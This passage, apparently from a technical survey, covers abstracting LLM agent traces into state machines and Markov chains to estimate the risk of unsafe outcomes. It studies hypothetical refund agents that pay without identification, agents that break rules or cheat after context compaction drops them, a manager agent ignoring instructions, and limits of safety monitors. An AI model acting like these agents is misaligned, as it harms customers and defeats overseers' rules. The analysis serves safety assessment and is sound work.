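When the predictor is tested on a model it wasn't trained on, it keeps on average about three quarters of its advantage over chance (a score of 0.5), but for one pair of models it scores only 0.54. This suggests that the four models fail in partly similar ways. Some of that similarity may come from the tasks instead of the harness, since all four models worked on the same tasks and may have failed on the same hard ones.

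Both explanations are partly right. The harness largely determines which steps can follow each other, so the graphs look alike. The model also affects how often an agent takes each step and what it does there, and the refund agent's 2% hazard is one such frequency. An assessor who replaces the language model should therefore re-estimate the probabilities, even if the graph stays the same. To separate the two influences properly, researchers would have to run the same language model in several harnesses on the same tasks. Cho and colleagues compared several models in one harness and left transfer to other architectures for future work.

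## Turning text and tool calls into symbols

Every finite alphabet leaves something out. The symbols Cho and colleagues use, for example, omit the arguments of tool calls. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between steps to record. If two steps have the same symbol, the learner can tell them apart only by the steps around them.

Suppose the refund agent pays $2,400 to a bank account that an unidentified customer has typed into the chat. Five kinds of abstraction function might record this step as follows:

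| Source of the symbol | Possible symbol | What the symbol omits |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | issue_refund | The amount, the account and the customer's status |
| Hand-written predicates | not identified, over $100 | The new account, unless somebody thought to ask about it |
| Clusters of text embeddings | cluster 7, mostly refunds | Probably the amount, possibly even whether the agent paid or refused |
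| Label from a language model | pays refund to new account | The exact amount |
| Predicates learned from traces | more than one earlier refusal | Anything that hasn't helped to predict the agent's next tool |

### What each kind of symbol keeps

Tool names are easy to extract without error, but many harmful actions use ordinary tools and are harmful because of their arguments. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested agents on nine rules, including a ban on emails to outside addresses and a spending limit of $100. An agent that exceeds the limit calls the same purchase tool as one that stays within it, so the paper's grading program has to inspect the arguments. An alphabet can capture the difference by using one symbol for purchases up to $100 and another for larger ones.

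Such a condition is a predicate, a yes-or-no question about the situation. In *ASQ-IT* (2023), a tool for explaining the behaviour of trained agents, a domain expert chooses the predicates. The abstract state is the set of predicates that hold, such as "in lane 1" and "behind a blue car". The risk monitor ProbGuard also uses predicates. Predicates suit known hazards, because the assessor can define the hazard in the alphabet. They don't capture what the expert didn't foresee, and ten predicates allow 1,024 possible states.

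Predicates about free text are harder to write. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for analysing agent logs and gives an example of a search pattern meant to find claims that a program cleans its input. The pattern also matches a sentence explaining that the cleaning stops only one kind of attack.

Clustering removes the need to write patterns. A program converts each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then groups nearby embeddings. The pipeline in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* chooses the number of clusters that makes them most compact and best separated. This criterion doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so even a compact, well-separated cluster can contain steps that are followed by different behavior. The experiments used simple features, such as tool type and error code, on controlled traces, so their good results don't show that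 clusters of free text make good states.

Embeddings can also miss differences that matter for safety. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a guard that compares embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction has kept its meaning. The guard caught none of 56 changes in meaning. Instructions to withhold and to administer a study drug, for example, had a similarity of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. The guard was worst at ranking changed quantities and weakened obligations ("must" to "should"). The test sets were small, and the two best of nine embedding configurations separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well (AUROC 0.79–0.90) when the amount of shared wording was equal. Embeddings may have trouble with quantities more generally. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models averaged 54% on a test of numerical details, where guessing would give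 50%.

Clusters nevertheless keep much of the information about whether an agent will succeed. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) clustered the steps of 50 runs per task and trained simple classifiers on the sequences of cluster numbers. Across three benchmarks and three language models, the best of these classifiers predicted success with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.95. Classifiers trained on averaged embeddings did better in five of the nine combinations and worse in four. But an agent can succeed at a task and still act unsafely. Gill and colleagues also clustered each task separately, so a cluster from one task has no meaning in another.

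Clustering doesn't require anyone to know in advance what to look for. In one of Dar's cases, a cluster showed that an agent was repeatedly investigating material outside the scope of its task, though each of those runs had looked successful on its own.

A language model can read the whole step and label it by meaning, as in the work of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues. This handles sentences that search patterns can't, but changing the alphabet means labelling every step again. Labelling errors can also look like the agent's behaviour. If the model labels 1% of refusals as payments, an agent that never pays improperly will seem to do so 1% of the time.

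The choice of alphabet determines which questions the state machine can be used to answer. Dar applied two alphabets to the same 87,140 steps, in which four language models judged whether warnings about security flaws in code were justified. The first used search patterns to label each step by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error, and the second used clustering to label steps by the subject of the code, such as database queries or redirects. Grouping the runs by subject showed that all four models correctly judged only about a quarter of the warnings about certain web-page flaws.

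The agents' activities revealed little about their verdicts. Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on a warning had investigated it almost as similarly as pairs that agreed. In one case, two models read the same three files in the same order, but only one reported a vulnerability. A state machine built from tool names would not distinguish these two runs before the verdict.

### When merging states is exact

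Every abstraction function merges many concrete situations into one abstract state. For a Markov chain, this is harmless if the chain is lumpable: merged states must have equal probabilities of moving to each merged class. Let p(x, z) be the probability of moving from state x to state z. For any two states x and y in the same class, and for every class E,

Σ p(x, z) = Σ p(y, z), where both sums run over all states z in E.

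The merged process is then itself a Markov chain, wherever it starts. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) defines the lumping error ε as the largest difference between the two sides.

The random refund agent meets this condition for the number of earlier refusals. The probabilities are 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 both after one refusal and after five, so a single state can represent all unidentified requests without losing information.

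The agent from the Alergia example, which pays without identification on 20% of repeated requests but never on calm ones, does not meet the condition. An abstraction function that writes both as "unidentified request" has a lumping error of 0.20, and the payment rate of the merged state depends on the mix of requests:

| | Calm | Repeated | Payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 90% | 10% | 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% |
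| Actual use | 10% | 90% | 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% |

The learned machine gives a rate of 2%, which is correct for the test runs but wrong by a factor of nine in actual use. Checking it on held-out test runs would not reveal the error, because they contain the same mix of requests. More tests of the same kind would only make the assessor more confident. With 10,000 requests, the 95% interval would be about 1.7% to 2.3%. If the alphabet had separate symbols for the two kinds of request, the machine would give rates of 0% and 20%, and the assessor could calculate the overall rate for any mix.

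A learner such as Alergia might recover this distinction from the order of steps, because a repeated request follows a refusal. It couldn't if the difference lay in the customer's tone or the amount.

A test of the Markov property on the same data can miss the error too. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (2013) gives an example with three states, two of which are merged. The first of these two never moves to the third state, and the second moves there with probability 7/8. In the long run the chain visits the second state twice as often as the first, so the combined state moves to the third with probability 7/12. The merged process is exactly Markov if the chain starts from its long-run distribution, even though the two original states behave very differently.

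Small differences between merged states can also add up. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) studies a related condition, which concerns the probabilities of entering merged states rather than leaving them, and notes that a general chain can't be expected to satisfy it exactly. In one series of examples with n states, these probabilities differ by at most 1/n, but the error in a single step of the reduced chain stays at 0.25 however large n is.

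### Coarse or fine symbols

Choosing how fine to make the symbols involves a trade-off between bias and variance. Fine symbols are more likely to satisfy lumpability, because a narrowly defined situation is less likely to mix different behaviour, but coarse symbols leave more data for each state. Coarse symbols also produce machines that a person can read.

Suppose the assessor has 1,000 test requests, 900 calm and 100 repeated. With one merged state, the estimated payment rate is 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points, which is 16 points below the rate in actual use. With two states, the estimated rate for repeated requests is 20%, give or take 8 points. The predicted rate in actual use is then 18%, give or take 7 points, which is imprecise but centred on the true rate. Adding nine more yes-or-no distinctions would create 1,024 combinations with about one request in each, too few to estimate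 any rate.

Smoothing doesn't solve this problem. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one imaginary observation of every possible transition, so that no transition has a probability of zero. In a machine with eight states plus success and failure, a state with 20 real observations gets ten imaginary ones. If the machine had 50 states plus success and failure, the same state would get 52, and 72% of its observations would be imaginary.

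Replay fitness is a poor indicator of whether an alphabet is too coarse, since it stayed almost perfect when Cho and colleagues used only two to four symbols. For a more direct check, the assessor can take each merged state from which the agent can reach the hazard, divide its recorded steps by tone, language or amount, and compare how often a payment follows in each group. A large difference is a reason to split the state.

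For safety, the best compromise is usually an alphabet that makes fine distinctions near the hazard and coarse ones elsewhere. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) applies the same principle to planning by separating merged states only where the plan needs the distinction.

### TriCEGAR

Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, propose a way to find these distinctions automatically. The name refers to counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). In CEGAR, a model checker looks for a violation in a coarse model. If the real system can't produce that violation, the program splits the abstract state responsible and tries again. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extended the idea to decision processes whose full model is known. With an agent, only traces are available, so TriCEGAR works as follows:

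1. At every tool call, it records the tool and a snapshot of variables that the developer has chosen, such as "tests passed" or the number of files written.
2. It builds a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about the snapshots. At each node it picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the agent's next tool, and it stops when no question helps enough. Each leaf of the tree is an abstract state.
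3. It builds a Markov decision process in which the choice of tool is left open. The probability that tool a leads from state s to state s′ is the share of recorded uses of a in s that led to s′. Transitions that never occurred are left out.
4. A model checker calculates the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools.
5. If the model violates a property, the program looks for the violating path in the recorded traces. If no run took that path, it splits the state at which the path departs from the recorded runs.

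The rule for choosing questions can overlook rare hazards. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each next tool. If refusing and paying are both tool calls, an unidentified request that leads to payment 2% of the time has an entropy of 0.14 bits. Separating calm from repeated requests in the test runs above reduces this to 0.07 bits, a gain of about 0.07. If the developer required a gain of at least 0.1 bits, the tree would not separate them and the nine-fold error would remain. A question that separates two equally common, harmless tools could still pass this threshold, because it can gain a full bit.

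The rule also ignores the next tool's arguments. A question that predicts whether the agent will refund $20 or $2,400 has no gain, because both refunds use the same tool. Koohestani and colleagues mention that the tree could instead predict whether the run eventually violates the property. This target would suit an assessor better, as long as the logs contain some violations.

Step 5 treats a path as spurious if no recorded run took it, but the agent may still be able to take it. For example, the random refund agent could refuse a customer four times and then pay them, though this never happened in the logs discussed earlier. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that the check gives no guarantee about unobserved runs. In step 4, the lowest probability of failure assumes the most favourable choice of tools, so a low value isn't reassuring, and an assessor should ask for the highest probability.

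The evaluation was small, and the prototype did not yet include the refinement loop in step 5, so the experiment shows that the pipeline runs but not that refinement improves it. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 ordinary traces of randomised file reading and writing, and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies. The prototype detected traces of unusual length and traces with unusual ratios of reads to writes, but the ratios also caused many false alarms. The researchers suggest that some abstract states were too general. They give no detection rates, and no result for malformed file paths, the only listed anomaly that occurs in a tool's arguments.

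### Running the agent on the abstract state

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, test an abstraction by giving it to the agent in place of the history. A program φ updates the state after every step:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁),

where oₜ is the latest observation and aₜ₋₁ the previous action. The language model sees only sₜ and the task instruction. If it still completes its tasks, the state contains enough information for them.

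The researchers find such programs by having the language model that runs the agent repeatedly alter and combine earlier candidates. A candidate qualifies if the agent's success rate stays within 10% of the rate with the full history and the input is shorter than with the starting program. On 254 new household and science tasks in text-based worlds, the agent succeeded in 81.9% of runs with the abstract state and 80.2% with the full history. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.8 to +5.3 percentage points. The abstract state shortened the agent's input by up to 71%, depending on the task. With only the most recent steps, totaling about the same amount of text, the agent succeeded in 71.9% of runs. For two of the ten kinds of task, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps.

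The programs are readable and track details such as the object the agent is holding and the places it has searched. Chittepu and colleagues also hid parts of the state to see which mattered. When they hid the record of which objects were already clean, success on cleaning tasks fell from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object.

These states contain names and lists that a learner would still have to group to get a finite alphabet. But if a company actually runs its agent this way, the task instruction and the abstract state together determine the probabilities of the agent's next action, which isn't guaranteed for an agent that reads its full history.

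### Does preserved performance mean preserved safety?

An abstraction that preserves task performance can still change how safely the agent behaves. Chittepu and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain why. Let J be the probability of success with the full history and J′ the probability with the abstract state. Let B be the expected difference between the two agents' action probabilities, added up over all steps. Then

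J − J′ ≤ |J − J′| ≤ B.

Agents that act almost identically succeed almost equally often, but the converse can fail because many different routes can complete a task. The search limits only J − J′, the loss of success, so the agents may still act very differently.

The proof of the second inequality requires only a yes-or-no outcome at the end of the run, so the inequality also holds if J and J′ are probabilities of harm. A small B therefore preserves safety as well as success, but is hard to achieve. To guarantee that the probability of harm changes by at most one percentage point over 20 steps, the action probabilities can differ by at most 0.05 percentage points per step on average.

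If every customer in the refund agent's tests is entitled to a refund, a program that discards the record of who has supplied identification won't lower the success rate, and the agent may even finish sooner by paying everyone immediately. Such a change is hard to notice in small tests. Chittepu and colleagues evaluated each candidate for a household task on 12 runs, and a hazard that occurs in 2% of runs would have only a 22% chance of appearing in that many.

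Experiments with context compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary, show how this can happen. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that earlier and more frequent compaction hardly changed the task scores of two leading models. But on programming tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build and 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. These results don't show that the missing rules caused violations, since cheating in the programming tasks began before the first compaction.

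Chen's experiments provide evidence that dropping a rule from the summary causes models to break it. None of the seven models broke a rule while the full history was visible, but after compaction they did so in 30% of runs. A closer check of 81 runs found no violations when the summary kept the rule, and violations in 40% of runs when the summary dropped it. With one model, removing the rule from a summary by hand led to violations in 60% of runs, and restoring it brought the rate back to zero. Chen designed the requests so that they could only be fulfilled by breaking the rule, and made the summaries very short, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use. A benchmark that counted fulfilled requests would have recorded these violations as successes.

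Rules that the harness repeats at every step are safer. Chittepu and colleagues always supply the task instruction separately, so their programs can't discard a rule it contains, and Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that compaction left intact. Rules and facts that first appear during the conversation, such as whether a customer has supplied identification, remain at risk. To protect them, a search for compact states would also have to require that the agent break rules no more often than before, in tests where it has the opportunity to break them.

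## Dependence on the whole context

Chittepu and colleagues gave their agent a short summary in place of its history, and it completed its tasks about as often as before. Most agents read their full history, or as much of it as fits in the context window, and any word in it can affect what they do next. A small state machine can describe such an agent only if most of those words make no lasting difference to its behavior.

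### Counting histories

A language model's context window limits how many tokens it can read at once. If the harness stores nothing elsewhere, the window's contents can serve as the state, so the model is a Markov chain with finitely many states, as *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) explains. But there are far too many states for this to help a learner. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) puts the number at about T^K for a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens. If both are 100,000, that is 10^500,000. Most of those contexts are gibberish, so a more reasonable estimate is T·b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that could plausibly come next. Even with b = 10, this gives about 10^100,000.

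An abstraction function reduces the number, but not enough. With 24 symbols there are 24⁸ histories of eight steps, or about 110 billion. Suppose a company has logs of 10,000 runs with 30 steps each, which makes 300,000 steps:

| Steps of history | Possible histories | Average observations of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 12,500 |
| 2 | 576 | 521 |
| 3 | 13,824 | 22 |
| 4 | 331,776 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 110 billion | 0.000003 |

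These counts include a separate state for every history, but a learner needs separate states only for histories that lead to different future behavior. An agent with a long memory may need few states. For example, the agent with the secret list of customer details can depend on something the customer mentioned 20 steps earlier, but it needs only 42 states. So a test of how far back the dependence reaches, like the one in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, can't establish on its own how many states an agent needs.

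### What the harness lets the agent store

Koohestani and colleagues classify agents by the memory that the harness provides between steps, and prove what kind of traces each class can produce:

| Memory between steps | Set of possible traces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Regular | A rule-based workflow |
| A stack of any height | Context-free | A manager that delegates nested subtasks |
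| Unlimited storage that the agent can read and change anywhere | Recursively enumerable | An agent that keeps adding to its own files and rereading them |

A finite automaton is enough for a regular set of traces, but a context-free set may also require a stack, from which the agent can remove only the top item. The agent adds an item when it starts a subtask and removes it when it returns to the parent task, so starts and returns must match like nested brackets. For a recursively enumerable set, some program can list all the possible traces, but no program can determine for every such agent whether it can reach a given hazard.

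Koohestani and colleagues illustrate the classes with three versions of an agent that books flights using the same tools. The first remembers only a few items, such as the destination, date and budget. The second can interrupt the booking to check a calendar and then return to it. The third can collect notes without limit and keep refining its search. Agents commonly alternate between reasoning and tool calls, and this design can belong to the first class or the third, depending on how much of its history the harness lets the agent reread.

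Combining agents can also change the class. A group of three agents, each with ten control states, has at most 1,000 joint states. But if the agents share unlimited storage, the group belongs to the third class, even if each agent alone would belong to the first. A step limit or storage quota makes the system finite again, but the number of states can still be as unmanageable as the number of contexts.

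These results concern which traces are possible under the stated limits, and a simple set of possible traces can have complicated probabilities. If the harness lets the refund agent either refuse or pay after every request, a one-state automaton describes everything the agent can do, but the probability of payment could still depend on every word the customer has written.

Koohestani and colleagues also state that a finite Markov chain or decision process reproduces the probabilities of the abstract traces if the abstraction is "exact for control", meaning that situations with the same abstract state permit the same moves. This condition is too weak for a Markov chain, because calm and repeated requests can permit the same moves but lead to payment at different rates. The merged states would also have to be lumpable, in the sense of the previous section. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge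 the related problem that the prompt acts as its own memory and can influence decisions through information that the harness isn't supposed to remember.

### A two-state source that needs infinitely many states

A finite PDFA cannot always describe an agent exactly, even when the agent has only two internal states and fixed probabilities. *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) analyses a source of this kind, which can easily be recast as a refund agent.

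Suppose the agent's private reasoning puts it in one of two states, "firm" or "wavering", and unidentified customers keep asking for refunds. A firm agent always refuses, and then half of the time it starts wavering and otherwise stays firm. A wavering agent pays half of the time and becomes firm again, and otherwise refuses and keeps wavering. The trace contains only the refusals and payments. This is a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states an observer can't see directly. It isn't a PDFA, because a firm agent's refusal can lead to either state.

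To predict the next payment, an observer has to keep updating the probability that the agent is wavering:

1. Right after a payment the agent is certainly firm, so it will refuse the next request.
2. After that refusal, it is wavering with probability 1/2. The probability that it pays on the second request is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
3. If it refuses again, there are three possible explanations. It was firm and stayed firm, it was firm and started to waver, or it was already wavering and refused anyway. Each has probability 1/4, and in two of the three the agent is now wavering. The probability of wavering is therefore 2/3, and the probability of payment on the third request is 1/3.

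The same calculation gives the later values:

| Refusals since the last payment | Probability that the agent is wavering | Probability that it pays next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| n | n/(n + 1) | n/(2n + 2) |

Every further refusal changes the probability of payment, so no two of these histories share a state, and an exact PDFA needs infinitely many states. Because the probability approaches 1/2 as refusals accumulate, an approximate PDFA can count the first 23 refusals separately and use one state for all longer series. With these 25 states, its probability of payment is never off by more than one percentage point. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point takes 250 states.

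A finite machine can thus predict well, but the one a learner finds may be only one of several that fit about equally well. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) fitted 36,600 candidate machines with one to five states to data from this kind of source. After 16,384 symbols, the estimate of how unpredictable the source was had settled on the right value, but the best candidate machine had a probability of only 8.63% and four others were about equally probable. The results were similar after 131,072 symbols. By contrast, for two other sources that a two-state machine can describe exactly, the right machine had a probability of 99.998% after 16,384 symbols. An assessor could therefore be wrong to read a machine's states as an agent's real stages even if the machine predicts the agent's behaviour accurately, because another log of the same agent might produce a different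 machine.

*Finitary Process Evolution I* (2018) describes infinitely many predictive states as the generic case, and notes that a learner with finite data can reconstruct only finite machines. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) gives the example of Mess3, a source with three hidden states but uncountably many predictive states.

Transformers can learn to keep track of such states. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3 and found that its activations closely reproduced the intricate pattern that an ideal observer's beliefs form. A finite approximation may still work well, because old symbols tend to lose their influence. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) analyzed transformers trained on the same source and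 found that the effect of earlier tokens on the current belief faded with distance. Both experiments used small networks and artificial data, so they show that transformers can track such states, but not how many states a customer-service agent has.

### How much earlier turns matter

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured memory in conversations with language models. They tested three open models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B) on questions that could provoke three behaviours: hallucination, refusal and sycophancy. For each model and set of questions, they generated 100 conversations in which each question resembled the one before. They then fitted a two-state Markov chain, in which the state was whether the model's latest answer showed the behaviour.

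| Behaviour and questions | Probability after an answer that showed it | Probability after an answer that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a correct answer | 55% | 23% |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 25% | 11% |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% |

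Simhi and colleagues summarise each chain by adding the probabilities of staying in each of its two states. The sum would be 1 if each answer were independent of the previous one. It ranged from 1.12 for hallucination on TriviaQA to 1.59 for refusal on Do-Not-Answer, and averaged 1.31. In a two-state chain, each turn multiplies the influence of an earlier answer by this sum minus 1. For refusal on SORRY-Bench, 19% of the influence would remain after three turns and 6% after five.

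The real influence may last longer, because a chain that depends only on the last answer is too simple. When Simhi and colleagues looked further back, the last answer had by far the strongest effect, but the second and third most recent answers also had an effect. Similarly, Cho and colleagues found that the last seven steps of an agent's run predict the next step better than the last step alone.

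Some of the apparent memory probably comes from the questions. If two similar questions are both dangerous, a model will tend to refuse both, even if it remembers nothing. When the questions were in random order, the average sum fell to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues interpret this as a weaker effect of history when the topic keeps changing, but the sum would also fall if the similarity of neighbouring questions had produced much of the original figure. Their more convincing test used only Llama and compared answers to the same question after different histories. The two probabilities added up to between 1.03 and 1.20, depending on the set of questions. History therefore has an effect, but probably a smaller one than the table suggests.

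In another comparison, Llama gave mixed answers to between 9% and 33% of the questions it received more than once in these conversations. Llama always chose the most probable token, so the differences came from the context, not from sampling. The effect may also exist in larger models. Simhi and colleagues found sums of 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. They didn't test refusal on these two because the providers' filters would have interfered.

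The conversations were artificial series of questions, without tools or real follow-ups, so the figures don't apply directly to agents. But they do suggest a gap in the common practice of testing each dangerous request in a fresh conversation. Such tests don't show how an agent responds just after complying with a similar request, when it may be least likely to refuse.

### Valid steps without a coherent state

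A state machine may also need more states to describe an agent than to describe the agent's task. The company's rules treat a customer who supplied identification before the first request the same as one who supplied it after two refusals. But the agent has read a different conversation in each case, so it may treat the two customers differently.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a test for this, based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each consisting of a start, a destination and a series of turns. The true state is the current intersection and the destination, which together determine the legal continuations. Their first measure, compression precision, checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same state. The second,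 distinction recall, takes the continuations that are legal from one state but not another, and measures the share that the model also allows from only the first. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
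|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Almost every next turn the models predicted was legal, but even the best model often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. The training data for the shortest-path models included few unusual routes, and most of these models' journeys failed once detours took them off familiar routes.

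Legal next steps are weak evidence because a program can often produce them without tracking the state. Suppose players drop disks into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Replay fitness in process mining has the same weakness. The study found the problem in GPT-4 as well as in small models trained on maps. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was only 0.21.

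*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), however, later examined the inside of the model trained on random walks and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. A map reconstructed from a model's outputs can't show whether the model has a bad internal map or uses a good one badly. The difference matters for explaining the model, but it matters less to an assessor predicting an agent's behaviour, which depends on the route in either case.

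Other researchers changed how the models were trained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reported raising the share of cases in which two routes to the same state led to identical continuations to 0.71. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a model to predict several tokens at once made it better at recognising equivalent routes but slightly worse at telling different states apart.

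Models can also merge states that they should keep separate. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each true state a random label, fine-tuned models on a few labelled examples and checked how the models extended the labels to new sequences. The models tended to give similar labels to different states that had the same legal next moves. When one model had to reconstruct boards from the game Othello, its boards were often wrong but still allowed the correct legal moves. For an agent, the corresponding mistake would be to confuse two customers because the same tools are available for both.

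An assessor can apply the compression test to a learned machine. The assessor picks two histories that the machine assigns to the same state, continues both with the same inputs and compares the agent's responses. If the payment rates differ, the state is too coarse. This requires test runs, because logs seldom contain the same continuation after two chosen histories.

### Building the state machine into the harness

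A developer can avoid part of this problem by making the harness itself a state machine. The language model then chooses only among the moves that the harness permits in the current state. For the refund agent, three states are enough:

| State | Permitted moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified | Reply; check identity | Identified, if the check succeeds |
| Identified | Reply; pay refund | Paid, after a payment |
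| Paid | Reply | None |

With this harness, the agent can't pay before the identity check has succeeded, whatever the customer writes and however the language model responds. An assessor can confirm this by reading a few lines of code. Three million clean test runs would be weaker evidence, since the failure rate could still be about one in a million. The guarantee holds even if the language model has a backdoor, but not if the harness has one.

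Such a guarantee holds only if the harness enforces the rule in code, because a language model can ignore an instruction, as the manager agent in the study by Fournier and colleagues did. The result of the identity check must also come from the tool itself, not from the model's account of it. Finally, the agent must have no other way to move money, such as a general command line or a second agent with its own access to payments.

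Koohestani and colleagues avoid calling such agents safe by construction. The harness guarantees only that the agent's moves follow a permitted order. A model checker can then compute other properties of the finite machine, such as how likely the booking agent is to book a flight before the user has confirmed it. But this requires the probability of each move, and the model's choice among the permitted moves can still depend on everything in its context.

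The developer could remove most of that dependence by starting every call to the language model with a fresh prompt that contains only the current state and the customer's latest message. The harness above has three states, so with two kinds of message the developer would have six distributions to estimate. At about 1,300 samples each, as calculated earlier for a 2% payment rate, that takes fewer than 8,000 model calls. However, the agent would forget everything else the customer has said. The latest message is also still free text, so each of the two kinds covers many wordings that might get different responses.

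The agent also still chooses the content of each step. In the state "Identified", it might refund $2,400 for a $20 blender or send the money to a stranger's account. The harness can prevent this by taking the amount and the account from the order record instead of from the model. Replies are harder to restrict because no list of permitted moves covers every acceptable sentence. The agent could reveal another customer's address or promise a refund the company doesn't owe.

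A built-in state machine guarantees more when its moves are more specific. It suits refunds and bookings, which need only a few narrow tools. A coding agent usually needs a tool that runs any command, and the harness treats every use of that tool as the same permitted move, whether the command lists the files in a folder or deletes a database.

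## Computing the risk of an unsafe outcome from a learned chain

To calculate risk, an assessor needs the probabilities of the moves between an agent's states, whether a developer builds those states into the harness or a learner infers them from logs. Each probability covers a single step, but the assessor usually wants to know how likely a whole run is to reach an unsafe state, however many steps that takes.

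### From one step to a whole run

In the random refund agent's Markov chain, a request from an unidentified customer leads to another request with probability 0.70, to identification with probability 0.28 and to an improper payment with probability 0.02. Identification and improper payment are absorbing states, meaning the chain never leaves them. "Unidentified request" is a transient state, because the chain eventually leaves it and never returns.

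The improper payment can come at the first request, with probability 0.02, at the second, with probability 0.70 × 0.02, at the third, with probability 0.70² × 0.02, and so on. The total is

0.02 × (1 + 0.70 + 0.70² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.70) = 0.067.

A customer makes an average of 1/0.30, or about 3.3, requests while unidentified. A hazard that occurs in 2% of requests therefore affects 6.7% of unidentified customers, or one in 15.

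With several transient states, the same calculation uses matrices. Let Q contain the probabilities of moving between transient states, and let the column u contain the probability of moving from each of them straight to the unsafe state. The sum I + Q + Q² + … then equals

N = (I − Q)⁻¹,

which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called the fundamental matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected number of visits to state j in a run that starts in state i. Multiplying N by u gives the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state from each starting point.

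For example, take the agent that never pays on a calm first request but pays on 20% of repeated ones. Suppose that after each refusal, 70% of customers ask again and 30% identify themselves:

| From | Repeated request | Identification | Improper payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Repeated request | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

A customer who has just made a first request makes 0.70/0.44 = 1.59 repeated requests on average, so the risk is 1.59 × 0.20, or 31.8%. A customer who has just repeated a request makes an average of 1/0.44 = 2.27 repeated requests, including that one, so the risk is 45.5%.

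*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also gives the risk of an unsafe outcome within d steps, which is (I − Qᵈ)Nu. If the random refund agent ends every conversation after three requests, the risk falls from 6.7% to 4.4%.

The fundamental matrix also shows how a small change in one step affects the risk of the whole run. If Q changes by a matrix Δ and u stays the same, the risk changes by approximately NΔNu. The first N gives the average number of times a run reaches the changed step, and Nu is the risk from the step's destination. Suppose a new greeting makes customers more persistent, so that 80% of requests lead to another request and 18% to identification. The approximation gives a risk of 8.9%, an increase of 2.2 percentage points, while the exact answer is 0.02/0.20, or 10%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends the approximation only for choosing which changes deserve a new round of tests.

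### When the sample contains no failure

These calculations used the true probabilities, which an assessor has to estimate. Suppose the assessor observes 30 requests from unidentified customers. The customer asks again after 21 of them and supplies identification after the other nine, and the agent never pays improperly. As calculated earlier, the probability of seeing no improper payment in 30 such requests is 0.55.

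The simplest estimate of each probability is its observed frequency, which makes the risk exactly zero. Smoothing avoids this, here with one imaginary observation of each outcome:

| Outcome | Count | Raw frequency | After adding one | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another request | 21 | 0.700 | 22/33 = 0.667 | 0.70 |
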